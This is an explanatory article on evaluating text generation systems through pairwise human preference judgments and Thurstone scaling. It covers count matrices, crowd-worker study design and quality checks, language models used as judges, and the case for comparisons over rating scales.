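# Scoring text generation systems from pairwise human preferences with Thurstone's method

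## What is compared and what a system score means

Pairwise preference evaluation measures how well computer systems write. Researchers give two systems the same task, show a person the two resulting texts, and ask which is better. They repeat this over many tasks and pairs of systems, then use a statistical model to turn the answers into one number per system, called the system score. Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the oldest such model in 1927.

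Thurstone started from laboratory work on perception, in which people compared small weights or shades of grey and reported which seemed heavier or darker. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he extended the reasoning to things that no instrument can measure, such as the quality of handwriting or school compositions, and in a companion study that year he had students compare crimes. Engineers later applied the method to images. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, present it as a tool for judging competing image reconstructions, and *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) applies it to video frames that software has filled in between real ones. Organisers of machine-translation contests had people rank competing translations of the same sentence. People later compared summaries, and then chatbots.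 On the website described in *Chatbot Arena*, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer.

### Systems, prompts and references

A system in this kind of study is a text-generating model or program with fixed settings. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the same model at two temperatures counts as two systems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

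Stiennon and colleagues used posts from the forum site Reddit as prompts, the inputs for which the systems had to produce texts. The task was to summarise each post in fewer than 48 tokens, or word fragments. Each post also came with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same prompt, which here was the poster's own summary. The judges were workers, people whom researchers hire for the purpose, usually through a crowdsourcing platform. Stiennon and colleagues found theirs through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms.

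Most automatic measures avoid the cost of workers by comparing each text with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE, the two most popular, count the short runs of words that the two share. But an open-ended task has many acceptable answers. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators write the correct English translations of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average. The annotators worked phrase by phrase, and software combined the phrases. Their pooled work produced some 21 billion translations for the median Arabic sentence. Many of these differ only in minor details, but such details still affect a measure that counts matching words. Even these sets were incomplete, since turning an independent human translation into the nearest one in the set took edits amounting to 19% of its length on average for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

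*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviewed two decades of criticism of such measures and concluded that comparison with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Most requests to chatbots are also open-ended, at least in one large sample. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model classed 26,070 of some 35,000 short English requests from real users as allowing several good answers and 8,817 as closed.

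The reference may also be the worse text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human preferences, and workers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. Some of that lead came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points. Even so, scoring summaries by their resemblance to the reference would have counted many of the model's improvements as errors. Researchers who compare texts in pairs can drop the reference or include it as another competitor.

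### From one comparison to a count matrix

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the public release of code and data from the same study, includes one full comparison. The prompt is a post from someone who has had a car crash, wants to know about Dutch law, and hopes for an investigation into how fast the other driver was going. One summary comes from a system labeled sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10, and the other is the reference. Before seeing the post, the worker wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, and the note for the reference reads "Unclear what happened." After seeing the post, the worker still chose the reference. The record lists the choice as 1 (the summaries are apparently numbered 0 and 1), along with the worker's ID code and a confidence of 8.

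A judgment is one worker's answer to the question of which of two texts is better. It is relative, so the worker need not find the text they prefer good, or even clear. Researchers also use judgments of this kind to train reward models, which are programs that learn to predict which text a person would prefer. Those predictions then guide the training of a language model.

Scoring uses only the fact that the reference beat sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10 once, and ignores the post, the notes and the confidence. Votes from chatbot users are handled the same way. In 2023 Arena, the organisation behind the chatbot website, released 33,000 conversations. Each record contains two model names, the conversation, the vote, an anonymous user code and a time, but a tally needs only the names and the vote.

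A system's win rate against another system is the share of judgments between the two that it wins. The win rate of system i against system j estimates the preference probability p(i,j), which *Active Evaluation* (2022) defines as the probability that people prefer a text from system i to one from system j on the test prompts. System i "beats" system j if p(i,j) is above one half.

A study of two systems can simply report a win rate. *RARE* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to write video scripts. Five doctoral students judged 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which system had written which, and three students judged each pair. A pair earned one point if the majority chose the first system, none if it chose the second, and half a point if there was a tie or no majority. The result is the average over the 60 pairs, in effect a win rate based on majority votes.

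Three systems already need more bookkeeping. The usual form is a count matrix, a table C whose entry C(i,j) is the number of times workers preferred system i to system j. Studies that allow ties can add half a win to each side. Here is a count matrix for three invented systems, X, Y and Z, after 420 judgments without ties:

| Preferred system | over X | over Y | over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 110 | 16 |
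| Y | 90 | – | 150 |
| Z | 4 | 50 | – |

Workers preferred X to Y 110 times and Y to X 90 times. The general formula for the win rate of i against j is

C(i,j) / (C(i,j) + C(j,i)),

which gives X a win rate of 110/200, or 55%, against Y. Against Z, X won 16 of 20 judgments (80%) and Y won 150 of 200 (75%).

### Why win totals are not yet a measurement

Win totals and win rates both depend on which opponents a system faced and how often. Adding up each row gives X 126 wins, Y 240 and Z 54, which puts Y far ahead. Y also has the higher win rate, 60% of its 400 judgments compared with 57% of 220 for X. Yet X beat Y in their direct comparisons and did better against Z than Y did. Y leads because half of its judgments were against Z, the weakest of the three, while X met Z only 20 times and faced Y in its other 200 judgments.

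Real data are uneven in the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* covers 128,287 votes on 53 chatbots, and some of the 1,378 possible pairs were compared far more often than others. Visitors wrote their own prompts, and hardly any prompt was used for more than one pair, so two chatbots' totals come from different questions as well as different opponents. Researchers can't always prevent this when they design a study. Tsukida and Gupta point out that comparing every pair may be infeasible when there are many competitors, but that a model can estimate scores without every comparison.

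If each pair were judged 100 times, with the same win rates as before, X would collect 135 wins, Y 120 and Z 45. These totals would rank the systems correctly, but the gaps between them would still mean little. Adding a second copy of Z would raise X to 215 wins and Y to 195, widening the gap between X and Y from 15 to 20 even though neither system had changed.

The totals don't measure distance, which was the problem that interested Thurstone in his study of crimes. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students a list of all 171 pairs of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they had to guess. He argued that such answers can yield a scale. Suppose 90% of the judges consider crime A worse than crime B, and 55% consider B worse than C. The majority order is A, B, C, but the judges were nearly unanimous about the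 first pair and nearly split on the second, so it is reasonable to place A and B much further apart than B and C. A ranking omits this difference because win rates of 55% and 90% both count as wins.

Win rates cannot serve directly as distances. If one system won 80% of its judgments against a second, and the second won 80% against a third, each would lead by 30 points over an even split. Adding the leads would put the first system 60 points over an even split against the third, a win rate of 110%. Win rates therefore need a conversion that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Thurstone's model derives one from an assumption about how perceived quality varies from one judgment to the next.

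### A scale with no natural zero

The conversion produces scores on an interval scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used the term for scales on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured, but whose zero point is "a matter of convention or convenience." Temperature is an everyday example. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change, however, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it is meaningless to call one day twice as warm as another on either scale. In general, replacing every value x on an interval scale with ax + b, where a is positive, loses no information. Here b moves the zero and a changes the size of the unit.

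Thurstone's study of crimes illustrates both choices. He put the zero at vagrancy, the offence that the students judged least serious, just to make all the other values positive. Seduction then scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562. Adding 10 to every value would leave the difference between them at 0.711 but reduce their ratio from about 1.5 to 1.06, so the scores don't show that the students thought seduction about one and a half times as serious as forgery. Thurstone also used two different units in the same year. For the same votes, the formula for the simplest case in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gives distances about 1.41 times as large as the method in the study of crimes does.

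Fitted to the count matrix above, Thurstone's model puts X at about 0.8, Y at about 0.7 and Z at 0, in the unit of the crimes study. X is again ahead of Y, despite having barely half as many wins. Setting Z to zero is a choice. Many researchers set the average of all scores to zero, which here gives 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. Multiplying the original scores by 100 and adding 1,000 avoids decimals and gives 1,080, 1,070 and 1,000. All three versions carry the same information. In each, X and Y are close together, and the gap between Y and Z is several times the gap between X and Y. Once the unit is fixed, a difference in scores also corresponds to an expected win rate. In the crimes study's unit, a lead of 0.7 amounts to roughly three wins in four.

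A single system's score has no such interpretation on its own. The matrix would look the same whether X, Y and Z all wrote badly or all wrote superbly. For the same reason, scores of 0.5 in two different studies do not show that the two systems are equally good, unless the studies share competitors that link their zero points. Thurstone's scores for crimes measured how serious several hundred students judged them to be, and he acknowledged that the students might be quite wrong by some outside standard. A system score likewise reflects the preferences of the particular workers who judged the systems' outputs, on the particular prompts they saw.

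## How crowd workers are asked to compare texts

The counts in a count matrix come from workers who are shown a prompt, some texts and a question. Researchers choose the prompts, the placement of the texts and the question, and any of these choices can change which system wins. Published papers often leave these choices out. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences and found that only 12.5% gave details such as the order of the texts or the method of randomisation.

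### From prompt to recorded answer

Researchers first choose the prompts. For a translation contest, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (*Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, 2013) collected 52 news articles from sites in six languages and commissioned translations of them, so that every entrant faced the same 3,000 sentences. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, 2025), who compared answers to search queries, drew 65 topics from the 301 in a public benchmark.

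Every system then produces a text for each prompt, ideally under the same conditions. Gienapp and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human writers, giving both the same instructions and the same 20 passages from a search engine. If a system picks its words partly at random, a single output may be unusually good or bad. For this reason, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected three outputs from each model for every task in *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of professional work.

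The worker should not know which system wrote which text, since a famous name might sway the answer. Even with the names removed, a text's style can still reveal which system wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the files' contents. They warn that judges may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and some of Grok's contained the name Grok.

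Researchers also have to decide which text goes on the left. Suppose two systems are equally good, but workers choose the left-hand text 55% of the time. A system that always appeared on the left would win 55% of the judgments and seem better. If each system appears on the left for half of the judgments, it wins 55% of those and 45% of the rest, or 50% overall. Researchers can balance the positions approximately by choosing the order at random for each screen, or exactly by following a fixed schedule.

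Researchers can ask workers which text they prefer overall or which is better on a single criterion, such as fluency. Van der Lee and colleagues found no standard set of criteria. Fluency was the most common, with 13 uses, while 25 criteria appeared only once each. They also report that researchers disagree about whether to ask about overall quality or separate criteria. Some ask only about overall quality, because workers' answers on separate criteria often correlate so strongly that the workers may not be telling the criteria apart. Others consider overall quality too abstract to judge directly and prefer to combine separate criteria, weighted by importance. Gienapp and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking about overall quality led people to give too little weight to factual accuracy. Researchers who ask about several criteria need a count matrix for each, and a system's rank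 can differ between criteria.

Finally, the software records the answer. A useful record includes the prompt's identifier, the names of the two systems, their positions, the worker's identifier and the choice. If worker 204 sees texts from X and Z for prompt 17, with X on the left, and chooses the left one, C(X,Z) increases by one. Researchers can use the worker's identifier to remove someone who clicked at random, the prompt's identifier to see whether a system's lead comes from a handful of prompts, and the positions to check whether workers favor one side.

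### System against system or system against reference

In a head-to-head design, the worker sees outputs from two systems for the same prompt. If the worker prefers system X's text to system Y's, X wins. The drawback is that this design can involve many pairs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and workers have to compare each new system with some of the old ones.

The alternative is to compare each output with the reference. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study did this without labelling the texts, so the worker who compared two summaries of the car-crash post could not know that one was the poster's own. The question was the same as in a head-to-head comparison, but a win meant that the worker preferred the system's text to a person's. The smaller trained model's 61% win rate therefore depends on how well Reddit users summarise their own posts, and would probably have been lower against summaries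 by professional editors.

If workers compare each system only with a reference, the count matrix has entries only in the reference's row and column, so any comparison between two systems is indirect. This can hide large differences. If half of the references beat every system and the other half lose to every system, each system has a win rate of 50%, even if workers would prefer one system to another on every prompt. Real references are less extreme, but when a reference is far better or far worse than all the systems, the judgments reveal little about which system is best. Reference-only designs also affect the margin of error, which a later section covers.

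Hidden references can make the workers look more consistent, too. In the 2010 translation contest, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), in *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, mixed human translations in with the systems' outputs, and judges tended to rank the human ones best. Two judges gave the same answer on a pair 65.8% of the time with these easy cases included and 62.6% without them. Since judges could choose either text or a tie, Callison-Burch and colleagues assumed that chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

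κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.487 with the references and 0.439 without them.

Researchers can also show judges the reference openly as a standard. Bojar and colleagues displayed a human translation above the systems' outputs and asked judges to rank only the outputs, so every win was over another system. Showing the reference helps judges who read the source language poorly, but it probably also favours translations that resemble it. For one German phrase about bowing before holy places, the reference was "Let's worship the holy places". The best machine translation, "Bow down to the holy sites", was closer to the German. Judges still ranked it first, but a judge who relied entirely on the reference might not have.

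GDPval is a recent and expensive example of comparison with a hidden reference. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write and complete the tasks, and used the resulting documents, spreadsheets and slides as references. The judges were other experts in the same occupation, not crowd workers. They saw the request and any accompanying files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work from best to worst. For each of the 220 tasks in the public subset, three experts judged each of a model's three outputs, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

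Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of the new ratings the experts preferred the model's work to the human's. They most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker, and in about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic. A loss to the reference can therefore mean anything from a slightly plainer slide deck to dangerous advice.

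The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as wins, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval result.

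Scores this high are a problem for a fixed reference, because the comparison cannot separate models once nearly all of them beat the human work on nearly every task. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with progressively stronger models, which would make the test a head-to-head comparison between models again.

### Ranking five translations at once

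In the 2013 translation contest, as many as 19 systems competed on a single language pair, too many for one person to rank. For each sentence, Bojar and colleagues drew five systems at random and asked a judge to rank their translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. Five translations form ten pairs, so each screen yields ten pairwise results if there are no ties, or seven if the judge ties three of the five.

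Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned 25 cents for ranking three sets of five texts, which gave up to 30 pairwise results for less than a cent each. Together with researchers from the competing teams, they produced 942,840 pairwise results, about nine times the previous year's total.

However, the ten results from one ranking are not ten independent judgments. A judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they never compared those two directly. Ten independent choices could come out in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, but five texts can be ranked in only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The other 904 patterns all contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a judge who has such preferences can't report in a ranking.

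Errors in the results from a single screen are also correlated. Each translation is in four of the ten pairs, so a judge who misreads one translation may get all four wrong in the same direction. A judge who misunderstands the source sentence may get all ten wrong. The win rates can still be right on average, because such mistakes affect different systems on different screens. But a researcher who treats the 942,840 results as independent judgments will underestimate the scores' margin of error.

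### Seven questions about each pair

Gienapp and colleagues collected CrowdRAG-25, one of the more thoroughly documented sets of crowd comparisons. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. For each of the 301 topics, hired writers and GPT-4o both wrote a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style article of about 250 words.

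The comparisons covered 65 of the topics, with six texts on each. Six texts form 15 pairs, so there were 975 pairs in all. Gienapp and colleagues repeated 377 of these with the two texts in reverse order, bringing the total to 1,352. Five workers judged each pair on seven criteria, which gives the published total of 47,320 judgments. The 420 workers came from Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Each questionnaire contained 15 pairs, took 25 minutes on average and paid $5.50, or $13.20 an hour. The judging cost $3,672.54 including pilot runs, fees and tax, or just under 8 cents per judgment.

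Workers could give a neutral answer to every question except the one about overall quality. The table shows the questions and how much workers agreed on each, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, but it handles any number of workers.

| Criterion | "Which response …" | All workers | Without the least reliable workers | GPT-4o and the workers' verdict |
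|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Logical coherence | is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Stylistic coherence | has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Broad coverage | looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Deep coverage | explains things more in detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Internal consistency | is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
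| Overall quality | is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Agreement among all the workers averaged only 0.19. It was highest for the two questions about coverage, perhaps because a worker can roughly count the aspects that a text mentions, and lowest for consistency of style. Gienapp and colleagues traced the disagreement to unreliable workers and to pairs of texts that were too close in quality to rank. Removing roughly the bottom quarter of workers raised the average to 0.41. For 290 of the 1,352 pairs, the five workers failed to produce a majority on most of the criteria, and leaving those pairs out as well raised agreement to 0.48. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the difficult pairs themselves and hardly agreed either, with an average alpha of 0.03.

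Gienapp and colleagues conclude that the corrected judgments are reliable, but the agreement figure of 0.48 overstates their reliability. MACE, the program that scored the workers' competence, has no answer key and relies on how well each worker's answers match everyone else's. Removing the workers who disagree most, and then the pairs that caused most disagreement, is bound to raise agreement, even if the people removed had good reasons for their answers. The expert check is better evidence that some pairs are too close to judge. A small comparison with ratings also favoured pairs. When workers rated 47 of the texts one at a time, agreement reached only 0.21 after the same correction for weak workers.

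The workers seemed to distinguish between the criteria. The correlations between their verdicts on different criteria ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 would mean that two criteria always produced the same verdict. Overall quality correlated most strongly with topical correctness, at 0.52. To compare the writers, Gienapp and colleagues ranked the six texts on each topic with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's, and graded them from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). On overall quality, GPT-4o's texts averaged 4.2 and the hired writers' 2.8. GPT-4o's bulleted lists had the highest average, at 4.9.

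#### Did the order of the texts matter?

The 377 pairs that workers saw in both orders allow a test for position bias. If workers favoured the first text, they should have agreed more with others who saw the pair in the same order than with those who saw it reversed. Average agreement was 0.18 for one order, 0.20 for the other and 0.18 for both together, so Gienapp and colleagues judged the answers robust to order. They also found no sign of fatigue, since agreement was 0.19 in the first half of a questionnaire and 0.20 in the second.

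This test can miss a fairly large bias. Suppose workers chose the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time. With agreement as low as it was here, a rough calculation suggests that the separate and combined figures would differ by only about 0.01, which is the gap Gienapp and colleagues observed. Their result therefore rules out a very strong preference for one position but not a moderate one. Counting how often workers chose the first text would be a more direct test. Until such counts are routine, balancing the positions is a simple precaution.

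#### A language model as judge

Gienapp and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the pairs that workers had seen in both orders. It received the workers' instructions and answered the seven questions once all together and once separately, which produced 10,556 judgments for $44.70, less than half a cent each. When it answered the questions separately, its judgments of overall quality mostly stayed the same after the texts swapped places, with an alpha of 0.86. But they agreed little with the workers' judgments, as the last column of the table shows. GPT-4o's answers to the different questions also correlated strongly with one another, so it may have formed one general preference and applied it to every question.

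The result concerns a single model from August 2024, which had written half of the texts it judged. Other automatic judges have come closer to people. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate their experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The researchers still recommend human judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the GDPval tasks with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. In a check with models from two other companies, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These figures measure agreement among the three models, which could share a preference that people do not have.

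### Choosing and checking the workers

Platforms let researchers filter workers by their record. Gienapp and colleagues accepted only people who spoke English as their main language, lived in a country where it is an official language, and had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%. Many people who pass such filters still do careless work.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States, with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers first took a qualification test. They studied six criteria for a good summary, restated the instructions in their own words, and then judged three summaries, answering yes or no on each criterion. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with their own. The last item contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction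 to ignore the task and select particular answers.

The attention check alone eliminated 62 of the 200 workers. Only 26 passed the whole qualification test with at most one mistake, and they went on to an endurance task, which involved scoring 40 summaries on a ten-point scale for about an hour. Twelve finished it. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the twelve. The cost was low partly because the qualification test paid only about $2 an hour, while the endurance task paid $7.50.

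Screening improved agreement. In the qualification test, average alpha rose from 0.25 to 0.41 when Zhang and colleagues excluded workers who failed the attention check. In the endurance task, one of the twelve remaining workers agreed poorly with the rest and, according to the time logs, submitted scores faster than most people could have read the articles. Excluding that worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. These workers were rating single summaries, but careless workers are just as much of a problem in comparisons.

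However, workers who agree with one another are not necessarily accurate. Three researchers who did the endurance task agreed with one another less than the best workers did, and on a sample of the data the selected workers matched expert judgments less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. Strict selection also changes whose preferences a study measures. Twelve people out of 200 are unlikely to be typical readers, especially when the researchers chose them for giving the researchers' own answers. Van der Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about expert judges, whose opinions predict those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent. Strict selection makes sense for a question with a right answer, such as whether a summary contradicts the article, but when the question is what most readers would like, it may remove some of the variation that the study should record.

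Researchers can also check workers during the task. Bojar and colleagues first had researchers rank the translations, then added pairs on which those researchers strongly agreed to the paid workers' tasks. They rejected work from anyone who saw at least ten of these control pairs and got more than half wrong. The remaining workers still agreed with one another less than the researchers did in nine of the ten language pairs. Stricter thresholds increased agreement up to a point. For Russian to English, kappa rose from 0.234 when workers had to pass half of the controls to 0.395 at 80%, but fell to 0.336 at 90%, which left only 849 pairwise results.

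Minimum completion times catch people who click without reading. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire finished in under ten minutes, which allows 20 seconds for each text. They estimate that a fast reader gets through about 120 words in that time, half of an average text, so a worker could pass without reading to the end. Even the average worker spent only 100 seconds on a pair, just enough to read two 250-word texts at 300 words a minute, with no time left to answer the seven questions. Many of the judgments are probably based on skimming. Experts who spend an hour on a comparison may notice errors that these workers miss, though ordinary users of a search engine skim too.

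None of these checks was designed to catch a worker who hands the task to a chatbot. Gienapp and colleagues did check for this among the people who wrote texts for them. They banned language models, saved each draft every 300 milliseconds, and replayed the typing to look for pasted passages, sudden jumps in length and an absence of typing errors. They found several cases of chatbot use in a pilot study. In the main study, they had 86 texts written again because the originals failed their checks for spam or writing assistance.

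Judges who use a chatbot are harder to catch than writers who do, because a judgment is a single click and leaves no draft to replay. Gienapp and colleagues logged their judges' clicks and the time spent on each page, but someone who pasted both texts into a chatbot and waited before answering could look like a careful reader. A chatbot can also follow the hidden instruction in an attention check. If several workers used the same chatbot, their answers would tend to match, and a program like MACE would therefore rate them as highly competent. In CrowdRAG-25, the low agreement between GPT-4o and the crowd suggests that not many of the 420 judges copied that model's answers, though they could have used a different one.

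## Why comparisons are often preferred to rating scales

The main alternative to comparing texts is to rate them one at a time. A worker gives each text a number, most often from 1 to 5, and researchers rank the systems by their average ratings. A scale with a few numbered steps is usually called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) calls averaged ratings the standard method in text generation research and notes that comparisons have become less common. The argument for comparisons is that ratings depend on the workers' habits as well as on the quality of the texts.

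### How ratings can mislead

Belz and Kow (2010) point out in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* that some workers avoid the extremes of a scale and others give high marks to almost everything. One worker's 3 can therefore express the same opinion as another's 4. A worker's standards can also drift during a session. A mediocre summary that would have earned a 3 at the start may earn a 4 after ten poor ones.

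Ratings can also cluster in a few categories. When most systems write fluently, most texts get a 4 or a 5, and a worker who has already given a good text a 5 can't rate a better one higher. Averaging the ratings also treats all the steps on the scale as equal. A worker might reserve 1 for gibberish and see little difference between 4 and 5, but a fall from 2 to 1 lowers the average as much as a fall from 5 to 4. In a survey that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

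Workers do not need a shared scale to compare two texts. A strict worker and a lenient one can both say that the same text is better, and a change in a worker's standards does no harm if it affects both texts equally.

Here is a small invented example of what can happen without comparisons. Two workers rate texts from systems A and B. Both think that A's texts are better by one point, but one worker is lenient and the other strict, and they happen to see different mixtures of texts:

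| Worker | Texts from A | Rating for each | Texts from B | Rating for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A's average rating is (2 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.6, and B's is (8 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 3.4. B appears well ahead, although both workers would choose A's text in every comparison.

Researchers can prevent this error by giving every worker the same number of texts from each system, but crowd workers often come and go as they please. Researchers can also subtract each worker's average from that worker's ratings. In the example, this puts A ahead again, but by 0.64 points instead of 1, because the lenient worker's average comes mostly from B's texts and the strict worker's average comes mostly from A's.

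### When rounding reverses a preference

Averaged ratings can put systems in the wrong order even when a single worker uses the scale consistently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove this using ideas from economics. They call the value a worker sees in a text its utility, and they assume the worker prefers the system with the higher average utility. They also make the generous assumption that utilities run from 0 to 5, the steps of the scale are equal, and the worker rounds each utility up to a whole number. Texts with utilities of 2.1 and 3.0 therefore both get a 3.

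A system's average rating is then its average utility plus the average amount that rounding adds. Write u for the utility of a text and r for the amount added. If A has the higher average utility, the ratings still put B first whenever

mean u(A) − mean u(B) < mean r(B) − mean r(A).

Suppose that every text from A has a utility of 3.0 to a worker, while half of B's texts have a utility of 2.1 and the other half 3.1. A's average utility is 3.0 and B's is 2.6, so the worker prefers A. But if the worker rounds up when rating, all of A's texts get a 3, while B's get equal numbers of 3s and 4s. This raises B's average by 0.9, to 3.5, and leaves A's at 3.0.

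Since rounding adds less than one point, a reversal can happen only if the two averages are less than a point apart. This is common, because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones. The proof shows only that reversals are possible, not how often they happen. For a reversal, B's texts have to fall just above the whole numbers and A's at or just below them. If both systems' texts are spread evenly over the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each average and the error cancels out.

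A finer scale shrinks the rounding error, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous one, such as 0 to 100. Different workers' numbers still aren't comparable, since one worker may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on an earlier proof that averaging across workers is safe if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible texts and gives them the same numbers. Researchers can come close to this in translation by showing workers a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence, but for a short story there is no single best text to show.

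Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticize ordinary comparisons, because a system that wins more than half of them could still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails badly. They propose asking about whole systems instead. Each worker reads several texts from both systems and then estimates, from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that system X is a better writer than system Y. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. As a check, they can also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

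Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method on stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Ninety crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, humans to beat the smallest model, and humans and the largest model to come out even. The estimates matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two. In the three comparisons between neighbouring sizes, workers gave the larger model a 69%, 63% and 58% chance of being better.

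The gap between the methods is smaller than this count suggests. The average ratings also put the four models in the expected order, but two of the differences were not statistically significant. In the remaining miss, workers rated the largest model 0.39 points above the humans, when a draw was expected. That expectation came from a study in which people could not tell the model's stories from human ones, but people can prefer a text without knowing who wrote it. The experiment also did not ask workers to choose between pairs of texts, so it offers no direct evidence for or against comparisons.

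### Do workers agree more when they compare?

In one of the earliest careful tests, Belz and Kow had people judge three sets of texts both by rating single texts and by comparing pairs. The sets were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short descriptions that picked out one item from a group of pictures, and encyclopedia entries in which systems had chosen how to refer to people. In the comparisons, workers moved a slider towards the better text, and further for a stronger preference.

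The table shows agreement as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly the workers ranked the systems. The last column shows the number of pairs of systems that differed significantly.

| Texts | Criterion | Screens judged (ratings / comparisons) | Agreement (ratings / comparisons) | Pairs of systems told apart (ratings / comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people | Clarity | 300 / 300 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 19 / 26 of 45 |
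| References to people | Fluency | 300 / 300 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 27 / 24 of 45 |
| Wind forecasts | Clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 24 / 34 of 55 |
| Wind forecasts | Readability | 484 / 1,210 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 23 / 32 of 55 |
| Picture descriptions | Clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 7 / 19 of 28 |
| Picture descriptions | Fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 15 / 22 of 28 |

Comparisons did better on clarity in all three cases, while agreement on fluency and readability was about the same. Comparisons also produced more significant differences for the forecasts and picture descriptions, but this is weak evidence because those experiments had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings, and more judgments reveal more differences in any format. The study of references to people is the fairest test because it used 300 screens in each format. In that study, comparisons did better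 on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that the fluency result was worse because workers compared each system only with the original human text.

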